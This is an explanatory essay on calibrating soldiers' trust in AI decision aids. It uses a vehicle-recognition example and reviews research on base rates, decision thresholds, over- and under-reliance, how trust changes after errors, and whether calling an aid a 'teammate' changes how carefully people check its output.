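If she trusts the aid at exactly 86 per cent, her trust matches its average performance. But it is too low in clear air, where the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and too high in dust, where the aid is right 50 per cent of the time. Her trust is well calibrated on average but has no resolution, because it does not change with the weather.

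Only one of these two errors does any harm. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a rule from Okamura and Yamada that compares the aid's reliability, the user's reliability, and the user's estimate of the aid's reliability. Over-trust means the user thinks the aid is better than she is when it is really worse, and under-trust is the reverse. In clear weather, the soldier compares her estimate of 86 per cent with her own 80 per cent and follows the aid, which is the right choice. In dust, she compares the same 86 per cent with her own 75 per cent, follows the aid again, and loses five right answers. If a bad week then lowers her trust to 70 per cent in all conditions, she will be right to reject the aid in dust, though only by accident, but she will also reject it in clear weather and lose twelve right answers.

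An estimate of 86 per cent for an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time shows too little trust by Lee and See's definition. The same estimate is acceptable under Taylor's rule because it leads to the right decision. Taylor's rule is probably more useful to a unit deciding what to train, since it identifies the mismatches that change what soldiers do. But it requires soldiers to know how accurate their own judgement is, and few units keep a record of that.

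Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration either. A soldier who trusts the aid at 60 per cent in clear weather and 20 per cent in dust has noticed that its reliability varies, but she still trusts her own judgement more in both conditions, so she never follows it.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the same point mathematically in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They call a prediction calibrated for a given grouping of cases if the probability it assigns equals the real frequency within each group. The weakest form puts every case into one group. By analogy, a tablet that displayed "86%" beside every red box would pass this test but be no help in dust. They prove that a rule for assigning each case to the person or the machine must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each does better. Such calibration is unattainable when the person relies on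 information that the system cannot observe. If the platoon leader heard over the radio that a friendly unit is driving captured trucks, the software cannot determine that it should defer to her, so she has to make that judgement herself.

### When a "hostile" label is right half the time

How much a label is worth also depends on how common enemy vehicles are, which statisticians call the base rate. Take a different invented aid, which detects 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the others. It watches a road on which 10 of every 100 vehicles are hostile. It will mark nine of those ten, but it will also mark nine of the 90 harmless ones. That makes 18 red boxes, of which half are right:

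P(hostile | label) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

If half the vehicles were hostile, a marked vehicle would have a 90 per cent chance of being hostile. If one in a hundred were hostile, the chance would be about 8 per cent. The aid classifies 90 per cent of vehicles correctly in all three cases, so a test of its accuracy would show no change. Soldiers who learned to trust its marks on a range full of targets will therefore trust them too much on a road full of market traffic. On the road with ten hostile vehicles in a hundred, 81 of the 82 unmarked vehicles are harmless, so a soldier can be far surer that an unmarked vehicle is harmless than that a marked one is hostile.

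A second look can make a doubtful label more reliable. The odds that a marked vehicle on this road is hostile are one to one. If two soldiers go forward and jointly judge it to be hostile, and their joint judgement is as accurate as the aid's, the odds rise to nine to one, or 90 per cent. This holds only if their mistakes are independent of the aid's. If they are looking through the same dust, or already know what the tablet showed, their agreement is weaker evidence.

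### What each mistake costs

Whether a 50 per cent chance is good enough depends on what she means to do about it. Let *p* be the probability that the "hostile" label is right. If she acts on it, she risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If she ignores it, she risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

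Suppose the action is an artillery strike, and she considers shelling a harmless vehicle nine times as bad as letting a hostile one go. The threshold is then 9/10, and a label that is right half the time falls well short. If the action is to halt the platoon behind a wall for five minutes, a miss might be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/20, and the same label is more than enough. So whether she trusts the aid depends on the action she is considering, even for one vehicle at one moment.

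In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted against a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle. Ten answered a pilot version that varied the rules of engagement. The soldiers wanted at least 60 per cent confidence, and the averages were between 70 and 80 per cent. By the formula, a threshold of 75 per cent implies that a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. In free-text answers to another questionnaire, some respondents wanted the system never to misidentify friendly troops or civilians, which no aid can achieve.

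Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that their samples are small. Their questions also concerned autonomous weapons, and people may set a lower threshold for an aid that leaves the decision to them. Such thresholds are also hard to apply, because a confidence of 75 per cent on a screen is the model's own estimate and may be well above or below the real chance that the label is right. A soldier who waits for 75 per cent on an overconfident model acts on worse odds than she intended.

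The formula also simplifies the decision by putting civilian and soldier deaths on one scale, which many people would refuse to do, and by leaving out the option of checking the label. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify a target, whatever the formula's result. If a check is quick and safe, it may be better than either acting on the label or ignoring it, and most of the practical skill probably lies in knowing when there is time to check.

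### Measuring reliance

To tell whether a soldier relies on an aid too much or too little, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw its advice. They can then set aside the cases where she already agreed with the aid, because those cannot show whose judgement she followed. In the remaining cases, over-reliance is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that she follows, and under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that she rejects.

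If the only possible answers for the 100 contacts described earlier are "hostile" and "not hostile", either the platoon leader or the aid must be right whenever they disagree. They might disagree about 27 vehicles, 16 in clear weather and 11 in dust, with the aid right on 14 of the 16 and three of the 11.

Two hypothetical sergeants, Reyes and Cole, see the same vehicles and make the same initial judgements as she did. Reyes follows the aid in clear weather and ignores it in dust. Cole does nearly the opposite. He can't see much in dust, so he adopts the aid's answer every time. In clear weather he trusts his eyes and adopts the aid's answer in only five of the 16 disagreements. The aid is right in four of those five.

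| | Reyes | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the aid | 89 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Final answer correct | 91 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Under-reliance | 3 of 17 | 10 of 17 |

A study that recorded only how often each sergeant agreed with the aid would show no difference between them, even though Cole ends up with fewer right answers than he would have without the aid. A researcher might also mistake agreement for a high rate of reliance, because a sergeant who never looked at the aid would still match it on 73 vehicles.

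*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to describe Cole's problem. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI when they disagree. Reyes and Cole have the same level, 16 in 27. The paper then compares a person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker and divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. A soldier who always followed the aid would get five fewer cases right than Reyes, all of it reliance loss. Cole gets 14 fewer right than Reyes, all of it discrimination loss, so urging him to trust the aid more or less would not address his problem.

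Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by whether each recommendation turned out to be right. Reyes follows the best rule available to her and still accepts two wrong recommendations and rejects three right ones, because nothing she could see set those cases apart. The over- and under-reliance rates count mistakes accurately, but they don't show that the soldier could have avoided them. The rates can also seem to conflict with overall performance. Researchers who sort the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, even when people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, a result that suggests they should have relied on it more. It is therefore best to report both rates beside the score that a sensible rule would have achieved.

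### How trust changes after an error

Studies reviewed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people's trust in automation rises when it succeeds and falls when it fails. A single measurement of trust can therefore be misleading, because it doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling. Two soldiers may give an aid the same rating today, even though one is regaining trust after a bad first week and the other is losing it after a good one.

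The first visible error seems to reduce trust the most. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites robot experiments by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure and less after later ones. It also cites work by Alzahrani and colleagues, whose participants came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. People may tolerate errors better once they have learned to expect them.

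Trust can swing widely as an aid succeeds and fails. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot that first succeeded and then failed at each of two construction tasks. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the first success and stood at 65.6 once the robot had failed and apologised. In the second task it reached 74.2, fell to 54.1 and recovered to 61.0. The second failure reduced trust slightly more than the first, unlike in the experiments by Nesset and colleagues, though the tasks differed. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found a gentler decline in how much people would bid to use an AI tool, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Surprisingly, errors on easy tasks did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones. None of this work tested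 people under fire, so it gives little indication of how far a platoon's trust would fall.

A soldier who is new to an aid may be reasoning well if her trust drops sharply after its first error. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple result from probability theory, estimates the chance of success next time as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts. After three right labels the estimate is 80 per cent, and an error on the fourth lowers it to 67. After 40 right labels the estimate is 98 per cent, and an error lowers it only to 95. A soldier with that much experience of the aid is overreacting if she loses a good deal of trust after one error, unless the error came in conditions new to the aid. If the 41st contact was the first one in dust, she should keep trusting the aid in clear weather and start a new count for dust.

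Luck affects a platoon's first opinion of an aid more than soldiers may realise. The invented aid is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather, so a platoon has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in its first ten contacts. Two platoons with identical tablets could easily form opposite first opinions of them. In dust the aid is right half the time, but about one platoon in six would see it get at least seven of ten contacts right, and might reasonably conclude that dust makes little difference.

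Soldiers also see only some of the aid's errors. They discover a false alarm if somebody walks up to the vehicle, but after an artillery strike there may be nothing left to identify. They may never learn of a hostile vehicle that the aid failed to mark, unless it opens fire. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin finding that people with little feedback on an AI's performance use rules of thumb, which can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Experience in the field will calibrate a soldier's trust only if somebody finds out what the vehicles were and tells her.

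### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers can ask people about their trust, watch what they do, or record signals from their bodies. De Visser and colleagues, for example, report that electrical activity in people's brains differed depending on whether the algorithm they were watching was reliable. Such recordings are interesting in a laboratory but hard to use on patrol. Questionnaires are by far the easiest method, but they measure only how much people say they trust the aid, not how much they rely on it.

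When the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in 2023, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust, according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. The Picatinny laboratory took on the center's work on armed robots and drones.

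Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events. Thirteen took part in a tabletop wargame under a retired general. Ten watched demonstrations of four drone systems, and 26 fought in a virtual environment built from the terrain and mistakes of earlier events. The others used real equipment in platoon and company exercises or on a firing range. Researchers lived alongside one unit for a month, put audio recorders on commanders and operators, and clipped cameras to the operators' uniforms. One event covered AI-enabled mission planning, but the systems were mainly weapons. The project is therefore more useful as a guide to methods than as evidence about decision aids.

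The team wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from studies of civilians or of young service members with little field experience. Two experienced soldiers helped draft it. It asked respondents to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering a flank, avoiding fire on friendly troops and staying concealed. The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the questionnaire measured trust, the groups should have made sense as parts of trust. Three concerned how well the device followed the mission plan, how dangerous or negligent it was, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from what the team expected. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed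 confusing questions that asked two things at once.

The three events that supplied the questionnaire answers had only 67 participants in total, which is few for such an analysis, so a better-worded version might well do better. But even a perfect questionnaire could not measure calibration without data on how well the system performed. The firing-range event came closest to supplying both questionnaire answers and performance data. The researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones succeeded at different rates, and asked about trust before and after. The event ended when all three drones had broken, and the team was still analyzing the data when the paper was published.

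In another experiment at the same laboratory, soldiers tried eight controllers for driving ground vehicles remotely, and some preferred one type but performed better with another (Barth, 2026). Dominic Cheng, the psychologist who ran the experiment, concluded that it is not enough to "give Soldiers surveys and ask what they like". The controllers were not AI systems, but how much soldiers like an AI aid could also differ from how well they use it.

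A soldier's behaviour does not always show whether she trusts the aid, since time pressure or a watching captain can make her follow a label she doubts. To calculate over- and under-reliance during an exercise, researchers would need her judgement before the label appeared, her decision afterwards, and the true identity of the vehicle. The organisers know the vehicle's identity, and cameras can record her decision. Her first judgement is harder to get, because asking for it slows her down and may make her look more carefully than usual. The most informative study would probably ask for it in a virtual environment, then use a field exercise to see whether soldiers behave the same way when they are not asked.

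### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people can list the possible states, options and consequences, even if they do not know all the probabilities. People facing a large-world problem cannot make these lists, and some of what they would need to know is unknowable.

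In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool's answer, since the left path was shorter, but that doesn't show whether taking it was a good decision. The hiker might have done better to ask which path was safer, or whether to wait for the fog to lift.

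Benk and Sokol contend that calibration needs three things that large-world problems lack. The first is a way to tell whether the AI's output was correct. The second is a stable standard of correctness, which an AI may undermine by changing what its user wants. The third is a fixed set of goals and options, so that the only question left is whether to accept the advice. They place that question in a hierarchy. The lowest level is the choice itself, the next is how to decide, and the highest is what the goals and options are. Relying on an AI is one of several ways to decide, and researchers who study only reliance ignore the others.

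The objection has little force for the red box, because somebody can go and check whether the vehicle is a tank. Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and Pfaff draws much the same distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Under decision theory, the platoon leader can also consider checking a label before accepting or rejecting it, and weigh the drawbacks of checking like those of any other option. But an enemy can take even this problem out of the small world. Once he starts to hang nets over his tanks or move troops in civilian lorries, the record of 100 contacts no longer describes the current situation, and trust that matched that record perfectly will be wrong.

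The objection is much stronger against the planning aid that recommended crossing at the ford. Nobody can look up whether the ford was the right choice. The major may also have started the evening wanting most to keep casualties low, then come to want speed after reading a fluent plan built around it. Her trust in the aid would then seem more justified, because she would be judging the plan by a standard she had partly taken from it.

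Parts of that plan are still small-world problems. The aid predicts how deep the water is, how long forty vehicles need to cross and how much fuel they will burn. A staff can compare these predictions with what happens on exercises, and learn to trust the fuel figures and doubt the crossing times. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and it is useful even if nobody can calibrate trust in the plan as a whole. The alternatives do not entirely avoid the problem of calibrating trust either. Pfaff wants commanders to know whether a system is good enough for a specific mission, environment and time. That comes close to asking for high-resolution trust, but in the whole headquarters instead of the software.

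Calibration cannot show whether the staff asked the aid the right question. The major asked for ways to seize the bridge. If the brigade's real need was to stop the enemy from using it, a few mines on the far road might have been enough, and an aid with a perfect record on river crossings would not have helped her see that. Benk and Sokol concede that it is hard to judge decisions by how people made them, because few would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury. People investigating a failed attack would also be drawn to judge the decision by its outcome. A battalion could still start by having its staff write down the goal and the options they see before anyone opens the aid, then compare that list with the options they later discuss.

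## Does calling the aid a teammate change how people use it?

Suppose an army issues tablets with identical software to two platoons. The instructor introduces the tablet to one platoon as a tool for recognising vehicles and to the other as the newest member of the team. If soldiers in the second platoon check fewer of the red boxes, the description has changed how they use the aid.

Some experiments on teammate framing measure only how much people like or trust the aid. Liking and trust can rise without changing how often people act on its advice.

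### A team name and a shared grade

Clifford Nass, who argued in 2007 that robots would fail as teammates, had studied computers as teammates a decade earlier. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items, including a compass, a pistol and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged comments on the items with a computer and made a final ranking. The researchers told some students they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and others they were individuals working with a "green computer". Separately, they told some students they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and others that only their own work would count.

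The name "blue team" had no detectable effect on how much students felt like the computer's partners, how highly they rated its information or how close they moved to its ranking. Expecting a shared evaluation increased all three. The F-statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and is around 1 when only chance is at work. For movement towards the computer's ranking, it was 10.80 for the shared evaluation and 0.23 for the name.

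That movement is a little disturbing, because the computer's ranking had no basis in desert survival. The program made it by rearranging the student's own ranking, so an item the student put second came fifth on the computer's list. Students who expected a shared grade moved further towards advice designed only to differ from their own rankings. Nass and colleagues measured how far the students moved, but not how accurate their final rankings were.

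The study had only 56 students, so it could also have missed a small effect of the name. The researchers suggest that a team name may work only where people infer from it that they depend on each other, which was hard for students who had just been told that only their own work counted. Soldiers would infer this more easily, since a platoon plainly depends on an aid that looks for the enemy. The word "teammate" might affect them more than it affected students in a Stanford laboratory, or it might add nothing because they already feel that dependence.

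### Liking, trust and performance

James Walliser, who led the experiment with one faulty drone among four, also tested the teammate idea in a game designed to train US Navy personnel to defend ships against missiles. *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, 2017) describes two experiments, each with 60 people. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) is the report on them to the US Air Force, which funded the research.

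In the first experiment, participants defended the ships with a partner they believed was either a person at the next computer or a piece of software. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a teammate and to aim for the best team score. They told the rest to treat the partner as a tool they could direct or bypass. Participants in the teammate group gave higher ratings on six of ten questionnaire measures, including trust, cohesion and confidence, whether they believed the partner was human or software, but they did not score better in the game.

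Each combination of partner and description had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in scores. *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent Enhances Affect and Performance* (Mead, Walliser and Shaw, 2017), by the same researchers, did report a gain in performance. The evidence for an effect on stated trust looks firmer than the evidence for or against an effect on performance.

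The second experiment tested an activity instead of a description. Before the mission, some participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner in an online exercise, while others played a cooperative version of Tetris with it. The goal-setters again reported more trust and cohesion, and this time they also did better on all three of the game's scores. Shaw concludes that formal team building may be necessary as well as the label, which fits O'Neill's finding that training people and machines together consistently helped. But the exercise also gave participants a plan, which would probably help even someone who thought of the partner as equipment, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bonding with the partner from the effect of having a plan.

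Walliser's software partner also defended ships itself, which a decision aid does not do. A high score in his game shows that the pair stopped missiles, but not whether the person would have noticed the partner making a mistake. Although the game was naval, neither account identifies the participants as service members.

Telling people that an AI is their teammate may not even make them think of it as one. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) had about 150 people read a description of a day's work in recruitment or research with help from an AI, which the text presented either as a tool or as a teammate. They then rated the AI from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate). The average rating was 28 among those who read the tool version and 31 among those who read the teammate version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

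The description did not change how people saw the AI, so Hoffmann and colleagues analysed those perceptions regardless of what people had read. People who saw the AI as more of a teammate reported much more team cohesion. The correlation was 0.80, so high that, as the researchers acknowledge, the two questionnaires may measure much the same thing. They still advise organisations that already use AI as a team member that it is beneficial for people to see it that way. Their data only weakly support this advice, because a correlation cannot show that the perception caused the cohesion, and a cohesive platoon could still follow the AI's wrong labels.

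### Catching errors in a colleague's draft

The largest direct test of whether the label affects checking comes from office work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 finance and human resources managers up to 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the author was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same for all three groups.

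The researchers scored each manager's review with a measure called F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors, and R is the share of the real errors that the manager flagged. Someone who flagged every line would have a perfect R but a low P, which the formula penalises. Across the whole sample, the label made no detectable difference. Managers in the tool group averaged 0.48, and those reviewing ALEX-3's work averaged 0.004 lower.

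Among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on an organisational chart, the average score was 0.44 for the tool's documents and about 0.37 for ALEX-3's. In the earlier survey from which the participants came, 23 per cent of the 1,261 managers had such an employer. Those reviewing ALEX-3's documents also asked for a further review in roughly 72 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent in the tool group, although the researchers docked their pay for asking if they had already caught most of the errors. When they divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents, they gave themselves about 42, compared with 51 in the tool group, and gave the AI about 27, compared with 19.

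The press coverage simplifies these results. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by several of the researchers, states that managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was an employee. It does not mention that the effect appeared in only one subgroup, or that there was no effect in the full sample.

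The subgroup is also fairly small. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 members, or some 60 for each version of the story. Managers were also not randomly assigned to firms with AI on the chart, so something else about those firms could explain why the label mattered there. Wiles and colleagues checked the managers' own use of AI, the industry and the size of the company, and none of these produced the same pattern.

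The versions also differed in how long the aid had been in use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers could reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an established assistant. But human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not review his work any less carefully, so the implied track record is probably not the whole explanation.

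If the result holds up, an instructor who calls the tablet a teammate in a first briefing may change very little. An army that gave a planning model a position on the battalion staff, with a title and a list of duties, would come much closer to what those firms did. The managers' habit of asking for another review would offer some protection in a battalion headquarters, where the intelligence officer can recheck a plan. A platoon leader who checks less carefully and hopes someone else will catch the error has no second reviewer.

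A second recent project, Nosratabadi's *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (2026), describes an experiment in which 400 people screened venture capital proposals with an AI that the researcher presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. According to its title, the teammate framing induces social loafing, the tendency to work less hard when others share the task. Loafing would explain poor checking without any change in trust. A lieutenant might doubt the aid as much as ever but search the treeline less thoroughly because the job no longer feels like hers alone.

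### Comparing an AI teammate with a human one

Many studies that seem relevant to the "teammate" label compare an AI partner with a human partner. Both partners have the role of teammate and differ only in whether they are AI or human, so the comparison doesn't help an army decide what to call its software. It is useful for deciding whether to replace an analyst with software.

In 2024, Eleni Georganta and Anna-Sophie Ulfert asked 127 people to imagine a new colleague joining their team, either a person or an AI. People considered the AI less trustworthy and felt less emotional trust in it. The two groups did not differ in cognitive trust, a judgement of whether the colleague is competent and reliable, or in how far they said they would act on that trust. Researchers at Delft similarly compared mistakes and attempts at repair by a human and by a robot. Neither study included the same AI called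 a "tool", so neither can show the effect of calling it a teammate.

In one experiment, people behaved almost the same whether a fellow player was introduced as a human or an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one program play ten rounds of a sharing game. The researchers introduced the program to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by half and was split equally among the four. A player got back only 0.375 of each token they contributed, but the group did best if everybody contributed.

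The 236 participants contributed almost the same amount in both conditions. The averages differed by 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five. People responded mainly to what the group had given in the previous round and to their own earlier habits. But they saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the fourth player had done, and even a program that never contributed had little effect on them. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups of this kind. A platoon leader, by contrast, sees every red box separately and sometimes learns which ones were wrong. The game shows that people can cooperate with an AI as readily as with a person, but it involved no advice, so it did not test reliance.

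*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, compared people who had an AI with people who did not. Individuals with the AI performed as well as teams without it. The experiment varied access to the AI but not what it was called, so despite the paper's title, it does not show whether calling an AI a teammate changes how people use it.

### Why the word might matter

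Psychologists and designers have proposed four reasons why a label could change behaviour, and they do not all point the same way.

Calling an aid a teammate might change how people use it because people respond to computers socially, even though they know better. Nass and his co-workers found that people rate a computer's performance more kindly when they give the rating on that same computer than when they give it on a different one. If habits of politeness carry over to machines, habits of teamwork might too, including going along with the team's opinion. The desert experiment supports this only in part, because the students went along with the computer when they shared its grade but not when they shared its colour.

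Another is that people expect a teammate to mean well. Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons, whose definition Hoffmann and colleagues quote, say that people see a machine as a teammate to the extent that they find it "altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronized". Benevolence matters to a soldier mostly because it lets her assume she will be told about problems. A well-meaning corporal would tell her if he was unsure about a vehicle or had stopped watching the treeline. If she expects the same of the tablet, she may be reassured when it gives no warning, even though this means only that the software has scored nothing above its threshold. In Hoffmann's data, people who saw the AI as a teammate also reported more trust in it, on a questionnaire that included whether it acted in their best interests. The correlation was 0.60, but it cannot show whether seeing the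 AI as a teammate led to the trust or the reverse.

Calling the aid a teammate might be useful because people expect machines not to make mistakes. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2002 that people come to automation with a "perfect automation schema", a belief that it will perform almost flawlessly. Someone who believes this has little reason to check the aid at first. Because the first error contradicts her belief, her trust may fall much further than it would after the same error by a colleague, whom she expected to make occasional mistakes. A soldier who thought of the aid as a teammate might therefore check it more at the start and forgive its errors more readily later. But she might instead keep believing that machines are accurate and also believe that this one is on her side, which would make her less likely to check it than before.

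None of the experiments on the label separates these possibilities. A more direct way to correct the expectation is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such a warning reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. An instructor who wants soldiers to expect errors can tell them so directly instead of relying on the word "teammate" to imply it.

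The last reason is that calling the aid a teammate can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about how they decide whether to use a language model. When interviewees thought of the model as a tool, they treated its output as a suggestion, a named person made the decision, and they attributed errors to the tool's limitations or to misuse. When they thought of it as a teammate, they found it hard to say who was responsible, and one researcher they interviewed said, "It's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore."

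This uncertainty made the designers more careful. They added reviews, narrowed the model's task or dropped the model, sometimes while accepting that it would have improved performance. The managers in the subgroup that Wiles and colleagues studied also shifted responsibility towards the AI, but they checked less. This is probably because the designers were deciding whether to build something they might later have to answer for, while the managers were receiving finished work from an employee the company had supposedly already accepted.

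Wiles gives a similar explanation in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. A manager who drafts an email with ChatGPT reads it before sending because her own name is at the bottom. Given an AI employee, she tends to assume that the organisation would not have assigned her a bad one. The managers who caught fewer errors also wanted more second opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply trusted the AI more. A questionnaire on trust might have missed the change. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* recounts another interview, in which a manager said that colleagues respond to their AI agent's errors with "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?", an exchange in which nobody asks who approved Kevin's work.

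Soldiers may be prone to the same assumption whatever the aid is called, because the army chose, tested and issued it, as it did their rifles. If so, calling the aid a teammate would add less harm than it does in an office. The label could still do harm after a bad strike, because a crew that talks about what the teammate got wrong may never discuss which crew member should have looked at the video.

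The designers saw a place for teammate language in brainstorming, where the output is provisional and a person clearly makes the final judgement. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote a software engineer who found the model as useful as another engineer, provided that "the final reasoning is yours". A battalion staff listing possible river crossings on the first evening is in a similar position, but a fire support officer approving a target is not, because his approval is the last step before the guns fire.

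### The experiment that is missing

Very few studies measure whether the label makes people follow wrong advice. Wiles and colleagues come closest, but their managers were checking a finished document for mistakes and had no earlier judgement of their own for the AI to change. Nass and colleagues recorded students' first and later judgements, but reported only how close the students came to the computer's ranking, not whether their answers became more accurate. None of the experiments on the label reports using soldiers. An experiment at West Point tested advice on a military problem, but it presented the aid as a team member in every condition that included advice, so it has no comparison group for the label.

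In the missing experiment, half the soldiers would hear the aid called a tool and half would hear it called a teammate, in otherwise identical scripts. Each soldier would judge every vehicle before and after seeing the aid's label for it, so that the researchers could compare over-reliance and under-reliance in the two groups. They would need both rates, because a word that made soldiers follow the aid more often in general would raise over-reliance and lower under-reliance.

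Finding enough soldiers would be harder. Suppose soldiers in the tool group give up a correct judgement for a wrong label 30 per cent of the time and those in the teammate group 40 per cent, a serious difference in war. If each soldier met one such case, the researchers would need about 350 soldiers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance. With ten cases each, they would need roughly 130 per group, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between any two answers from the same soldier. The Picatinny laboratory's six events reached 114 soldiers in total. Assigning whole platoons to one script or the other would be more realistic but would require still more soldiers, because soldiers pick up habits from one another and from their sergeant.

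## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Results from three military groups count against the common fear that soldiers will obey AI advice without question, but none comes from a platoon that had used an aid for months. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of similar age and education. Australian trainee officers almost entirely ignored AI labels, whether the labels were right or wrong. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from an AI system than on information from a human officer.

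### Nine thousand civilians and ten aircraft

The West Point study repeated an experiment first run on civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten test aircraft, five easier and five harder, from pictures that hid some features partly or completely.

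After giving a first answer, participants received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. In about one case in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. Participants were told either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. The survey randomly assigned the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right.

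Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the cases where they could. They did so more often when the aircraft was harder to identify or the adviser was described as well tested. After AI advice, people who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. The good performers switched about 20 per cent of the time if the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent if it was not, while the poor performers switched at much the same rate either way.

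Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. They thought people with no background in AI would distrust it, those with some would trust it too much, and those with a lot would judge it better. They gave each participant a background score from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score.

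The curve comes from a formula for the log-odds of switching:

log-odds = constant + 1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

where *B* is the background score and the constant stands in for the other variables. The squared term makes the curve turn downwards, at a score of about 0.42. At least three-quarters of participants scored below that. The 16 per cent appears to be the formula's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score in the summary data, 0.86, the formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people who knew nothing about AI. The simple averages also rise and then fall, so the bend is probably real, but the evidence for what happens among experts is thin. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

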